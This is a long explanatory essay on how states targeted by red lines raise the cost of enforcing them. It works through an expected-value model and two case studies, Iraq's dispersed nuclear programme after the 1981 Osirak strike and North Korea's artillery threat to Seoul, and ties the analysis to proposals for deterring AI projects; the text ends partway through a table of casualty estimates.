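# How a threatened state raises the cost of enforcing a red line, from nuclear programmes to AI projects

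## What enforcing a red line costs, and how a target can raise the price

A red line is a stated limit, backed by a threat of force or another severe penalty against anyone who crosses it. Governments draw such lines most readily around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria's government against using chemical weapons in its civil war, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark how far Iran could go in enriching uranium. A 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would extend the practice to artificial intelligence. States would deter a rival from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage or strike its project.

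The threatening state draws the line and would have to enforce it. The target is the state or project on the other side. Targets usually respond to the threat. They can bury what the threatening state says it will destroy, spread it over many places, or arrange for other people to suffer if an attack comes. The wording of the threat stays the same, but carrying it out costs more, and if the cost rises high enough, the threatening state would rather let the target cross the line.

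### What makes a threat believable

Political scientists treat red lines as a form of coercion, a subject whose vocabulary comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In *Coercion Theory*, a guide to that vocabulary for military readers, Biddle (2020) stresses Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force. Coercion threatens future pain but leaves the target a choice, which brute force takes away. A red line against a weapons programme involves both. The warning is coercion, while the air strike that might follow is brute force because the attacker can destroy a factory without the owner's consent.

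Some red lines tell the target not to start something (deterrence), and others tell it to stop or undo something (compellence). Robinson, Diehl and Pack note in *Crossing the Red Line* that compellent lines usually come with a deadline, while a state simply holds a deterrent line, perhaps for years. A target facing a deterrent line may therefore have years to move its facilities underground.

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatening state would carry it out. It can lack credibility because the state is bluffing or, as Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment*, because a state that makes a threat sincerely may change its mind when the moment comes. Countermeasures matter most against the second kind of state, because it will weigh the risks again before acting. Schelling's example is Hungary in 1956, when the West stayed out as Soviet forces put down an uprising. On his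 account, Western governments thought the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though they did not think it was stronger than the West or expect to come off worse in a war.

Enforcement cost is the total loss and harm that the threatening state expects from acting. It includes the forces used up, any repeat strikes, retaliation, harm to third parties, and the legal and diplomatic consequences that Robinson and colleagues set out. On their reading, international law permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, and building a weapon is not an armed attack. A state that strikes anyway may find other governments less willing to cooperate with it afterwards, and may draw the condemnation that would otherwise have gone to the state that crossed the line.

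### The rule

One inequality captures most of this. A rational state enforces its red line when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the strike works, V is the value to the threatening state of stopping the project, and C is the full enforcement cost. The state pays C whether or not the strike succeeds, which is why p multiplies only V.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a successful strike is worth 100 to the attacker (V), the chance of success is 0.9 (p), and the strike costs 40 (C). The expected gain, p × V, is 90, well above the cost, so the threat is believable. The target then moves its project underground. The chance of success drops to 0.4, and the cost rises to 60 because the attacker needs heavier weapons and more aircraft. The expected gain is now only 40, so a rational state would no longer strike, even though the wording of its threat is the same.

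A weak countermeasure may have no visible effect, because the threat in the example started with a wide margin. With p at 0.9, the cost could have risen from 40 to 90 before the threat failed, and with the cost at 40, p could have fallen to 0.4. The result also depends heavily on V, which the target can do little about. A state that believes its survival is at stake will attack even when the odds are poor and the cost is high. If the threatening state valued stopping the project at 200 instead of 100, the expected gain from striking the buried site would be 80 against a cost of 60, and the strike would go ahead.

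However, no amount of determination makes up for a p close to zero, as when none of the attacker's weapons can reach the site. *Credibility Matters*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, quotes Henry Kissinger's remark from the early 1960s that deterrence is a product of power, will and the opponent's assessment of both, and that it fails if any one of them is zero. The same goes for p and V.

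Strikes often delay a weapons programme without ending it, in which case V is the value of the delay. An analyst can assign a small V to a three-year delay, or set V to the value of permanent prevention and include the later strikes in C, but doing both counts the strikes' failure to end the programme twice.

The target can do this calculation too, as well as one of its own. Suppose crossing the line would gain it 50 if nobody responds, and a strike would leave it 100 worse off than not crossing (these figures are also invented). Crossing then pays off on average as long as the target puts the chance of a strike below one in three. A countermeasure therefore only has to make the other side hesitate often enough to keep the chance below that level, even if the site remains vulnerable.

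Schelling gives a reason to doubt that states decide this way. He argues that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would badly hurt the state that made it, as long as the other side believes it, and that a state can make its threat believable by cutting off its own retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. This increases what the state would lose by backing down. Striking the buried site would leave leaders 20 worse off, but they would still strike if they expected to lose 25 by letting the crossing pass. Schelling thinks a government like the American one would find it hard to commit itself this way, because opponents expect it to reconsider and find a way to offer one more chance.

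How much a state loses by backing down is disputed. The usual view is that a government which lets one line go will find its next one ignored. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, disagrees. In a comment reported in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”* (Marquez 2014), he says that a country's credibility in a crisis comes from its power and interests, and that others will believe a threat it can carry out and has reason to carry out, even if it has bluffed before. His book *The Credibility of Power* draws its evidence from German decision-making in the crises of the 1930s. If he is right, the inequality includes nearly everything that matters, because power affects p and C, interests affect V, and past promises have little effect. A target would then gain more from putting its facilities under a mountain than from studying its opponent's record.

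### What each countermeasure changes

A countermeasure is anything the target does to make enforcement more costly or less likely to work. Biddle cites the political scientist Richard Betts's definition of deterrence, in which an enemy holds back if it knows that the defender can defeat its attack or respond with unacceptable damage. Betts had ordinary defence in mind, but his definition also fits the target of a red line quite well, because the target is in effect deterring the state that set out to deter it. The target can defeat an attack by burying and dispersing its facilities, or use hostages to threaten unacceptable damage.

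Burying a site is one form of hardening, which also includes reinforcing the site, defending it and securing its computers. Burying mainly affects p, because a bomb may not reach the chamber and the attacker may not know where under the rock the chamber lies. It also raises C because the attack requires more force, as in the worked example. The attacker can respond by building better weapons, as the United States did when it developed a special bomb for sites like Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. Burying a site adds little to what the attacker suffers afterwards.

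Dispersal means spreading the project over several sites so that no single strike stops it. Suppose the target builds five sites like the open one, each of which a strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying, and any one of which can carry on alone. The attacker must now destroy all five. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and p × V falls from 90 to 59. If C stayed at 40, the strike would still be worthwhile, and the target would need nine sites to bring the expected gain under 40. But five sites also raise C, because the attacker needs more aircraft and probably a second round against whatever survived the first. If these add more than 19 to C, the threat fails with only five sites.

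Dispersal makes a project more vulnerable if its sites depend on one another. When each of the five sites performs a step that the others cannot, destroying any one of them halts the work, so the attacker has five chances to succeed instead of one. Dispersal therefore protects a project only if its sites can do one another's work, and the number of sites doesn't show whether they can.

Hostages here are people or assets outside the project that the target can harm, or that a strike would harm, if the threatening state enforces the line. They raise C without changing p. North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul is the standard example. Suppose the shelling of a city would be a loss of 200 to the threatening state, and its leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that the target would do it. That raises C by 60, from 40 to 100, and a strike with a 0.9 chance of working is no longer worth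 making. Schelling argues more generally in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the credibility of a threat depends on how much the adversary can hurt in return.

Unlike rock, this sort of protection works only if the threat behind it is credible. Biddle, following Schelling, observes that hostage-takers who kill the hostage lose their leverage, because the other side no longer has a reason to concede. Likewise, a target that shells the city loses its protection and invites a much larger war. The 30 per cent in the example is the threatening state's guess at how likely the target is to carry out its threat, and that guess can change.

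Harm from the strike itself is different because it doesn't depend on a decision by the target. Robinson and colleagues give the example of Syria's chemical weapons plants, where bombing might have released the agents into the air and perhaps killed more civilians than the chemical attack that prompted it. A target that puts a dangerous plant near a town raises C without making a threat.

### The clock

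The calculations so far have compared a site before the countermeasure with the same site after it. While the target is still working on the countermeasure, the "before" figures apply. The threat holds only if the threatening state can detect the countermeasure, decide what to do and strike before the target finishes.

The timing of detection can decide whether a strike comes soon enough. In another invented example, a tunnel takes eighteen months to build. If satellites detect the digging after four months, the enforcing government debates for six, and its forces take two to assemble, the strike comes in month twelve, before the tunnel can shelter anything. If nobody notices the digging until month eleven, the same debate and assembly times delay the strike until month nineteen, after the tunnel is finished.

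The middle step can be the slowest. A government that wants the UN Security Council's approval needs nine affirmative votes and no veto from a permanent member. Robinson and colleagues list Sudan, Bosnia and Syria among the cases where the Council has been prone to stalemate. Waiting for approval may lower the diplomatic part of C, but the target can keep digging in the meantime, which lowers p.

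The time a target needs to cross a red line also limits how long the threatening state has to act. For nuclear weapons, breakout time is the period a country would need to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. In December 2021, *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) put Iran's breakout time at probably as little as a month. It estimated that Iran would need a further year or two to build a bomb that a missile could deliver, but that this later work would be much harder to detect and stop because inspectors do not track it. A red line drawn at a late stage can therefore give the threatening state very little usable time, even when the target needs much longer to reach it.

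Hiding a military project, such as a tunnel, gains the target time against a patient rival but may provoke a nervous one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in a large shift of military power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters the state from investing and peace holds. If the investment can escape notice, the state may be tempted to complete the shift before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone describes the reasoning of a nervous rival, which expects a conflict five years from now to be worse than one today.

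### Reading real cases

With real programmes, it matters whether the target began a countermeasure before or after the line was drawn. A tunnel started after the line may be a response to it, but an earlier tunnel cannot be. The state may have dug the earlier one out of a general fear of air attack or because a previous war taught it to. Both kinds lower p, but only the later kind is evidence that drawing a red line causes targets to protect themselves, and even then the dates alone don't prove it. Robinson and colleagues similarly warn that if a target never crosses a deterrent line, it does not follow that the line succeeded in stopping it.

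Leaders decide whether to enforce a red line based on what they believe enforcement will cost, which can differ from the actual cost. Biddle quotes the political scientist Karl Mueller as saying that deterrence happens in the mind of the potential aggressor, and Mueller adds that states often choose on the basis of misperception. Schelling borrows an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the London police leave a chemist alone because he carries explosives in his coat and a trigger in his hand. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them.

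In the first example, where p × V is 90, leaders who wrongly believed that C was 95 would hold back from a strike even though C was really 40. Leaders who believed p was still 0.9 after burial had cut it to 0.4 would attack and probably fail. Such estimates usually become public years later, if at all, while the tunnels and guns can be counted. A history of a red line based on the hardware can therefore easily miss why a government acted or didn't.

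### Three terms from AI

An AI project has physical parts, such as data centres, and parts that are only information, such as a model's weights. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, and the largest now draw hundreds of megawatts or more. A training run is the long computation, in one data centre or several, that produces an AI model. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can copy them like any other file.

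## Iraq's dispersed nuclear programme after the 1981 strike on Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that Iraq bought from France in the mid-1970s and installed at Al Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad. Reactors produce plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb (the other is highly enriched uranium). Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab bomb. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before Iraq had started it up.

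Israel stated its red line the day after the strike. Its announcement, sent to the UN Security Council as the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), justified the raid and warned that "under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against Israel's people. The policy became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. The warning set no technical threshold, and Iraq had no reason to think it was a bluff.

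The Israeli government also explained its timing. It had information that the reactor would start up in July or September 1981. It said that bombing the reactor after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people, which no Israeli government could contemplate. Switching the reactor on would have given Iraq the same kind of protection as Syria's chemical plants, so Israel attacked before then, while a strike would still put fewer civilians at risk.

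### From one reactor to several secret plants

Uranium enrichment gave Iraq another route to a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, and enrichment raises that share to the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon. The machines that do this can sit in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes Iraq's switch from plutonium to enriched uranium as a way to make the programme less vulnerable to accurate bombing.

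David Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, draws on Iraqi documents and his own work with the inspectors. He reports that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment before the strike in June 1981, but that by Iraq's own account its leaders decided to pursue it only afterwards. The decision therefore came after the red line was stated, but because the raid had taken place only a day before that statement, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

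Saddam chose Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, to run the work. He had held Jafar in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. According to political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Saddam brought Jafar back in September 1981 and told him that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

Later that year the Iraqis compared the available methods and chose electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter ions curve more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it. According to Albright, the method was also attractive because the main equipment was not on export-control lists, Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes, and a breakdown in one separator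 did not stop the others. The second choice was gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier. The Iraqis thought gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, were too difficult at that stage.

Progress was slow, and Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav firm to build its first electromagnetic production plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, until 1987. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, using only Iraqi builders. Tarmiya was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, while an American weapons designer later thought Iraq needed about 35 kilograms for a bomb. Using partly enriched uranium as feed would have raised the output of both plants, and Iraq now planned to make it by chemical enrichment instead of diffusion.

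In August 1987 another group left Tuwaitha for a site at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, where it began work on centrifuges with extensive help from German experts. Inspectors attributed the move mostly to a personal quarrel between Jafar and the group's leader, Mahdi Obeidi, and to the group's doubts about the electromagnetic method. Fear of bombing may have had little to do with it. Scattered sites can therefore make a programme look more carefully planned for survival than it was.

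Estimates of how large the programme became are hard to reconcile, but each describes a programme several times larger than the one Israel bombed. Reiter says it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The U.S. Air Force survey cites the inspector David Kay's figure of more than 20,000 people, which presumably includes everyone the programme employed. Albright estimates that the enrichment work alone cost more than $1 billion.

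Iraq hid this growth partly by staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared sites. Jafar argued that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions, while inspectors who stayed would confirm that Osirak was in ruins. According to Reiter, the KGB, the Soviet security service, also taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse factories, mask their heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair. Managers kept projects separate from one another and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, used several names for the same place.

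### What the bombers knew in 1991

The next attack came in January 1991, when a coalition led by the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. Destroying Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical capabilities was an explicit aim of the air campaign. Because the coalition was already fighting over Kuwait, bombing a nuclear site added little to the burden of the war.

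On 16 January 1991 the planners' target list contained two nuclear sites, the complex at Al Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war it contained eight. The Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of the eight as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still operational, so the destruction of the programme appeared nearly complete. By October 1991 inspectors had found 21 facilities, 16 of which they classed as main facilities.

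Two of the missing sites, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, were in the American target database before the war, but analysts did not understand what the buildings were for. The Americans never attacked another site, Furat, because they took it for a general industrial plant, according to a Pentagon spokesman in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

| Site | Role in the programme | How the coalition treated it |
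|---|---|---|
| Al Tuwaitha | Main research complex | On the target list from the start |
| Al Qaim | Uranium mine | On the target list from the start |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment | Added during the war as a suspected nuclear site |
| Ash Sharqat | Copy of Tarmiya | Bombed as a suspected missile site |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design | Added in the last days of the war |
| Furat | Nuclear facility | Never attacked |

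Once the bombing began, Iraq also moved nuclear fuel and critical machinery out of Tuwaitha and similar sites and left them in nearby fields, where even an accurate strike on the original buildings would miss them.

Unlike the pilots, the inspectors had the right to enter Iraq's sites. Iraq's defeat and Security Council Resolution 687 gave them that right, though Iraq resisted. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) records that the Iraqis turned a team away from sites in June 1991. In September, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed machine tools for centrifuges that the Iraqis had removed from buildings to keep them from the inspectors.

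The Pentagon had described Al Atheer as "neutralized", but IAEA staff were still examining some of the site's facilities in depth for the first time on their eighth inspection, reported to the United Nations in late 1991. According to FAS, they later destroyed buildings and equipment there and at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Qa Qaa. Iraq had declared that its centrifuge work took place at Tuwaitha, and the IAEA took years to confirm its suspicion that the real site was Rashdiya. By July 1997 the agency had sent 34 teams and carried out 573 inspections, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, 1997).

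The U.S. Air Force survey concluded in 1993 that the bombing had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. That probably understates the campaign's effect. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected, and inspectors learned of a crash programme that Iraq's leaders had ordered in August 1990. The aim was to make one bomb within six months from imported highly enriched uranium that the IAEA was monitoring. Albright reports that the work was several months behind when the bombing stopped it, and that Iraq was unlikely to finish a device before the summer or end of 1991. The air campaign interrupted Iraq's quickest path to a bomb, but it was much less effective against the enrichment programme, which Iraq had spent a decade hiding.

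### Finding a site and reaching it

Iraq's countermeasure made it hard for analysts to identify which of the country's many industrial buildings mattered. Reaching the targets was not difficult, because coalition aircraft controlled the sky and the F-117 could hit a single building. The coalition wrecked Ash Sharqat, which was 85 per cent complete, without knowing that it was an enrichment plant.

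The inequality in the previous section used p for the chance that a strike works. For a hidden site, p has two parts:

p = (chance of identifying the site) × (chance of destroying it once identified)

Hiding a site lowers the attacker's chance of finding it, and burying it lowers the chance of destroying it once found. In the earlier example of five interchangeable sites, the attacker knew where all of them were and had a 0.59 chance of destroying all five. If it had only a 0.4 chance of identifying each site, its chance of destroying any one of them would drop from 0.9 to 0.36, and its chance of destroying all five would drop to 0.36⁵, or about 0.006. Even a bomb that never failed would raise that only to 0.4⁵, or about 0.01.

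This calculation is too favourable to the target in one respect, because it treats each discovery as independent, when a single defector or captured archive can expose many sites at once. Kamel's defection had a similar effect on what remained of Iraq's secrets. Burying a site under rock still protects it after an informant has revealed its location.

Only some of Iraq's sites were interchangeable. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat could in theory do each other's work, and centrifuges offered a third source of enriched uranium. Weapon design was more concentrated, with much of it at Al Atheer. An attacker who knew about every site could have struck Al Atheer first and perhaps delayed the whole programme. But secrecy protected Al Atheer as well as the interchangeable plants, and the planners added it to their target list only as the war was ending.

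The coalition had the same problem when it hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. It mounted about 1,460 strikes against Iraq's ballistic missile forces, and aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers. Iraq later admitted to having had 19. The U.S. Air Force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. UN observers on the ground could not tell some of the decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

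An attacker can improve its chance of identifying sites by spending more on satellites, agents and analysis, so part of the effect of hiding them is to raise C, the enforcement cost. But planners have to know that the extra spending is needed. According to the survey, planners in 1991 do not appear to have asked how far Iraqi deception could reduce the effect of even precise bombing, although Iraq had had ten years to learn from the strike on Osirak.

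Syria relied on secrecy alone to protect the reactor it was building at al-Kibar, in the Deir ez-Zor region. It had neither buried the reactor nor built a second one, so once Israel had identified the building, one raid in September 2007 was enough to destroy it. The raid carried a real risk of retaliation. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, counts all-out war among the risks of such strikes, particularly between countries that share a border, as Israel and Syria do. Israel accepted that risk to strike a reactor it had located and expected to destroy.

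### Did the strike speed Iraq up?

Iraq's programme grew after 1981, but that doesn't prove that the strike was a mistake. Judging the strike requires comparing what happened with what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. There are few other cases to check this against, since attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

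Reiter argues that the reactor was a poor way to get a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that Osirak could make 1 kilogram a year in its ordinary configuration, Iraqi scientists 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. At those rates, making enough for one bomb would have taken anywhere from under a year to five years. Iraq would also have struggled to hide the work, because it would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel. In Reiter's view, the strike removed a reactor that outsiders could watch and made Saddam more committed to a programme hidden from them.

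Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought the inspections were much weaker than that. After an Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for months on the pretext that the plant was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. That answers the concern about 1980 fairly well, but it doesn't show what Saddam would have done a few years later with a working reactor and a stock of irradiated uranium.

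Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed conclusion than Reiter's. It finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" to Osirak, meaning that an attack succeeds as a military operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

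The main argument for the strike is that it forced Iraq onto a slower route to a bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter describes and disputes, holds that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enrichment, where supply and engineering problems defeated it, and that the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 proves this. *Striking Osirak*, an opinion article in the Jerusalem Post, similarly claims that the raid delayed Iraq's programme long enough for the inspections after the Gulf War to end it. Reiter's best reply is that by 1991 Iraq had still not solved several problems of weapon design, including the explosive lenses that compress the core, and would have faced the same problems with plutonium.

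Iraqi records and testimony establish that the leadership committed itself to enrichment after the strike, and Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the strike. Enrichment went badly, and Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The evidence is much weaker on what Iraq intended before June 1981. Iraq denied that it ever meant to make plutonium secretly in Osirak. Khidhir Hamza, a former official in the programme, dated Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979, but Kamel called him a professional liar. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, said that the weapons programme began only after the raid, which Reiter thinks is probably an overstatement. Because Osirak never ran, no archive can show whether French technicians would have caught Iraq diverting plutonium from it.

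The claim that the strike gained enough time also depends on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981. Reiter cites Albright's estimate that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Without the war that followed the invasion, Israel would have had until about then to find the plants and enforce its red line again.

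## North Korea's artillery and the threat to Seoul

North Korea protected its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, through the harm it could do to Seoul, the South Korean capital, if anyone attacked. Unlike Iraq, it could not rely on outsiders not knowing which buildings mattered. American satellites had watched the area since 1960, and in 1980 one of them photographed the foundations of a new reactor (Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, 2004, *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite*). The reactor started up in the mid-1980s. Each load of its fuel would yield about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads, once a reprocessing plant had separated it from the spent uranium. That plant stood in the same complex and was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields. An attacker knew exactly where to aim, and in 1994 the Pentagon was sure it could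 hit the targets.

### Guns within range of the city

About 10 million people live in Seoul and 24 million in the wider metropolitan area. The city's northern neighbourhoods are 30 kilometres from North Korean territory, according to *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025), the most detailed public study of the artillery threat. The demilitarized zone (DMZ), which extends two kilometres on each side of the border, is largely free of troops. North Korea keeps about 70 per cent of its major weapons in the region just behind it.

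North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but most of them cannot reach Seoul, and two types account for nearly all the danger to the city. The Koksan, a 170-millimetre self-propelled gun, fires an ordinary shell 40 kilometres, far enough to hit the northern edge of Seoul from a few positions close to the DMZ. A rocket-assisted shell goes 60 kilometres but carries less explosive and is less accurate. The gun fires only about two rounds every five minutes. The other weapon is a truck-mounted launcher for 240-millimetre rockets with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It fires all 12 or 22 of its rockets in a minute or two and can then drive away.

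RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, estimates that North Korea has 432 guns and 432 launchers. Anderson and Press assume that 70 per cent are near the DMZ, that two-thirds of those face Seoul, and that 80 per cent of those work. That leaves about 162 guns and 162 launchers. Ju Hyung Kim, a South Korean defence analyst, gives a similar total of about 100 guns and 200 launchers in the Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea's Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated*.

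North Korea shelters many of these weapons at 170 to 200 hardened artillery sites within 60 kilometres of Seoul. About two-thirds of the sites are simple sheds next to firing positions, and the rest have bunkers cut into hillsides, with concrete roofs and metal doors. Crews probably have to roll each weapon out, fire it and roll it back, because the blast would injure them if they fired from inside.

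### What was there before the dispute

Most of this equipment is too old to be a response to an American threat over Yongbyon, because the Pentagon did not start planning a strike there until 1994. The American designations for the Koksan (M-1978 and M-1989) and the rocket launchers (M-1985 and M-1991) normally give the year in which American analysts first identified each model. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, ordered deep fortifications in the early 1960s in case of an American nuclear attack, and a Nautilus Institute briefing book described the hardened sites in 1986.

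The move forward is harder to date. Kim traces the threat to Seoul to the 1990s, when North Korea began to prioritise long-range weapons positioned to hit the capital. American worries about Yongbyon were growing in the same years, so some of the build-up may have been a response to them. But much of it was in place very soon after the crisis, if not before. Bruce Bennett of RAND estimated that by about 1995 North Korea might have been able to fire up to 200,000 long-range rounds into the South on the first day of a war.

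When Washington proposed sanctions in 1994, North Korean officials said they would treat them as an act of war and turn Seoul into a "sea of flames". Iraq had needed most of a decade to build its secret plants, but North Korea already had its guns and only had to issue a statement to use them as a threat in a new dispute.

Most of the weapons that clearly came after the crisis have a longer range. North Korea now has about 100 KN-02 missiles, which can travel 120 to 170 kilometres, and a newer rocket launcher, the KN-09, for targets well behind the front line. According to NBC Philadelphia's *Missiles Aren't the Only Threat From North Korea*, the longest-range systems can hit places 200 kilometres from the border. Seoul was already within range, so these weapons mainly put more of South Korea at risk.

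### June 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea expelled the international inspectors and prepared to take the fuel rods out of the Yongbyon reactor. Reprocessing them would have given it enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to destroy the complex. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense who worked on the plan, described it in a 2003 interview, Frontline's *Ashton Carter*. For each building, the planners worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy it. The reactor contained graphite, which can burn, as it did at Chernobyl, but they were confident they could collapse the building on top of the plutonium without starting a fire that would spread radiation. The plan used cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to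 war* (2017).

In the inequality, p was close to 1, and nearly all of C came from the war that might follow the strike. In Frontline's *William Perry*, also from 2003, Perry says he thought a strike was "quite likely" to set off North Korean military action, possibly even an invasion of the South. In the invented example used earlier, p × V is 90 and the strike itself adds 40 to C. If retaliation would bring a further loss of 200, the attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds one in four.

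The casualty estimates for that war were very high, but none isolated the effect of artillery on Seoul. Ashton Carter recalled expecting "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", including American and Korean soldiers and civilians on both sides. In April 1994 South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014). The most often quoted numbers come from the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, which reports that military leaders told President Bill Clinton in May to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. Those figures cover dead and wounded soldiers in a full-scale war, and civilian casualties would be additional.

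Accounts differ on why the strike never happened. Cumings (2004), in *Wrong Again*, says that Clinton came close to launching it and that Jimmy Carter, who was visiting Pyongyang as a former president, secured a freeze at the last minute. Perry says that he had already set the strike plan aside, without rejecting it, because it might start a war, and that the administration had turned to sanctions. He wanted to send more troops to South Korea before imposing sanctions, because he expected sanctions to raise the danger of an attack and thought reinforcements would greatly reduce allied losses.

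On 16 June Perry was briefing Clinton on three options for those reinforcements when Jimmy Carter telephoned to say that Kim Il Sung would stop the programme in return for a different type of reactor. The strike was still under discussion that week. The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown* describes Perry going over it with his commanders two days earlier. But Carter's call did not interrupt an order to attack. This evidence suggests that the damage expected from a war had kept the strike in reserve, and that Carter's visit ended a build-up that might have led to war even without a strike. Perry was defending the resulting deal when he gave this account, so he had some reason to play down how close the strike had been, though he told much the same story in 2017.

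Officials who expected the same war disagreed about whether a strike was worth the risk. Ashton Carter thought it was, because he put a very high value on keeping North Korea from getting the bomb. To deter retaliation, he would have warned the North Koreans before the strike that lashing out at the South would be the end of their regime. He accepted that nobody could promise Clinton the warning would work.

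The United States was threatening to strike, but most of the people at risk were South Koreans. Endangering people in a third country raises the cost of enforcement only as far as the state threatening to strike cares about them or needs their government's help. Perry said in 2017 that Americans had to care about South Koreans as much as about their own citizens. Ashton Carter made the more practical point that South Korea would suffer most from an attack, so it was unrealistic to expect its support for a strike until diplomacy had visibly failed.

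In October 1994 the two sides signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze work at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. The Diplomat's *How North Korea Deterred an American Invasion in 2002* (2024) credits the North's conventional forces with helping to prevent American attacks in 1994 and again later. Perry's testimony supports that claim for 1994, but he was worried about the whole North Korean army, not only the guns facing Seoul.

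### Counting the dead in Seoul

Published estimates for a bombardment range from a few thousand deaths to 300,000. Some of the spread comes from carelessly reporting "casualties", which normally includes the wounded, as deaths. Axe's *250,000 Dead in Seoul* reports a Defense Department estimate of up to 250,000 casualties, but its headline describes them all as deaths.

The more careful studies, by Bennett (1995), Cavazos (2012), Barnett (2020), and Anderson and Press (2025), give estimates that are much closer together. Cavazos, a retired U.S. Army officer, published his full method in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*. RAND's later study, Barnett's *North Korean Conventional Artillery*, covers five scenarios and estimates how many people would be outdoors, indoors or below ground when the shells arrived.

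| Study | Scenario | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett | Three to five minutes of fire on the Seoul area | Up to 7,500 killed or incapacitated |
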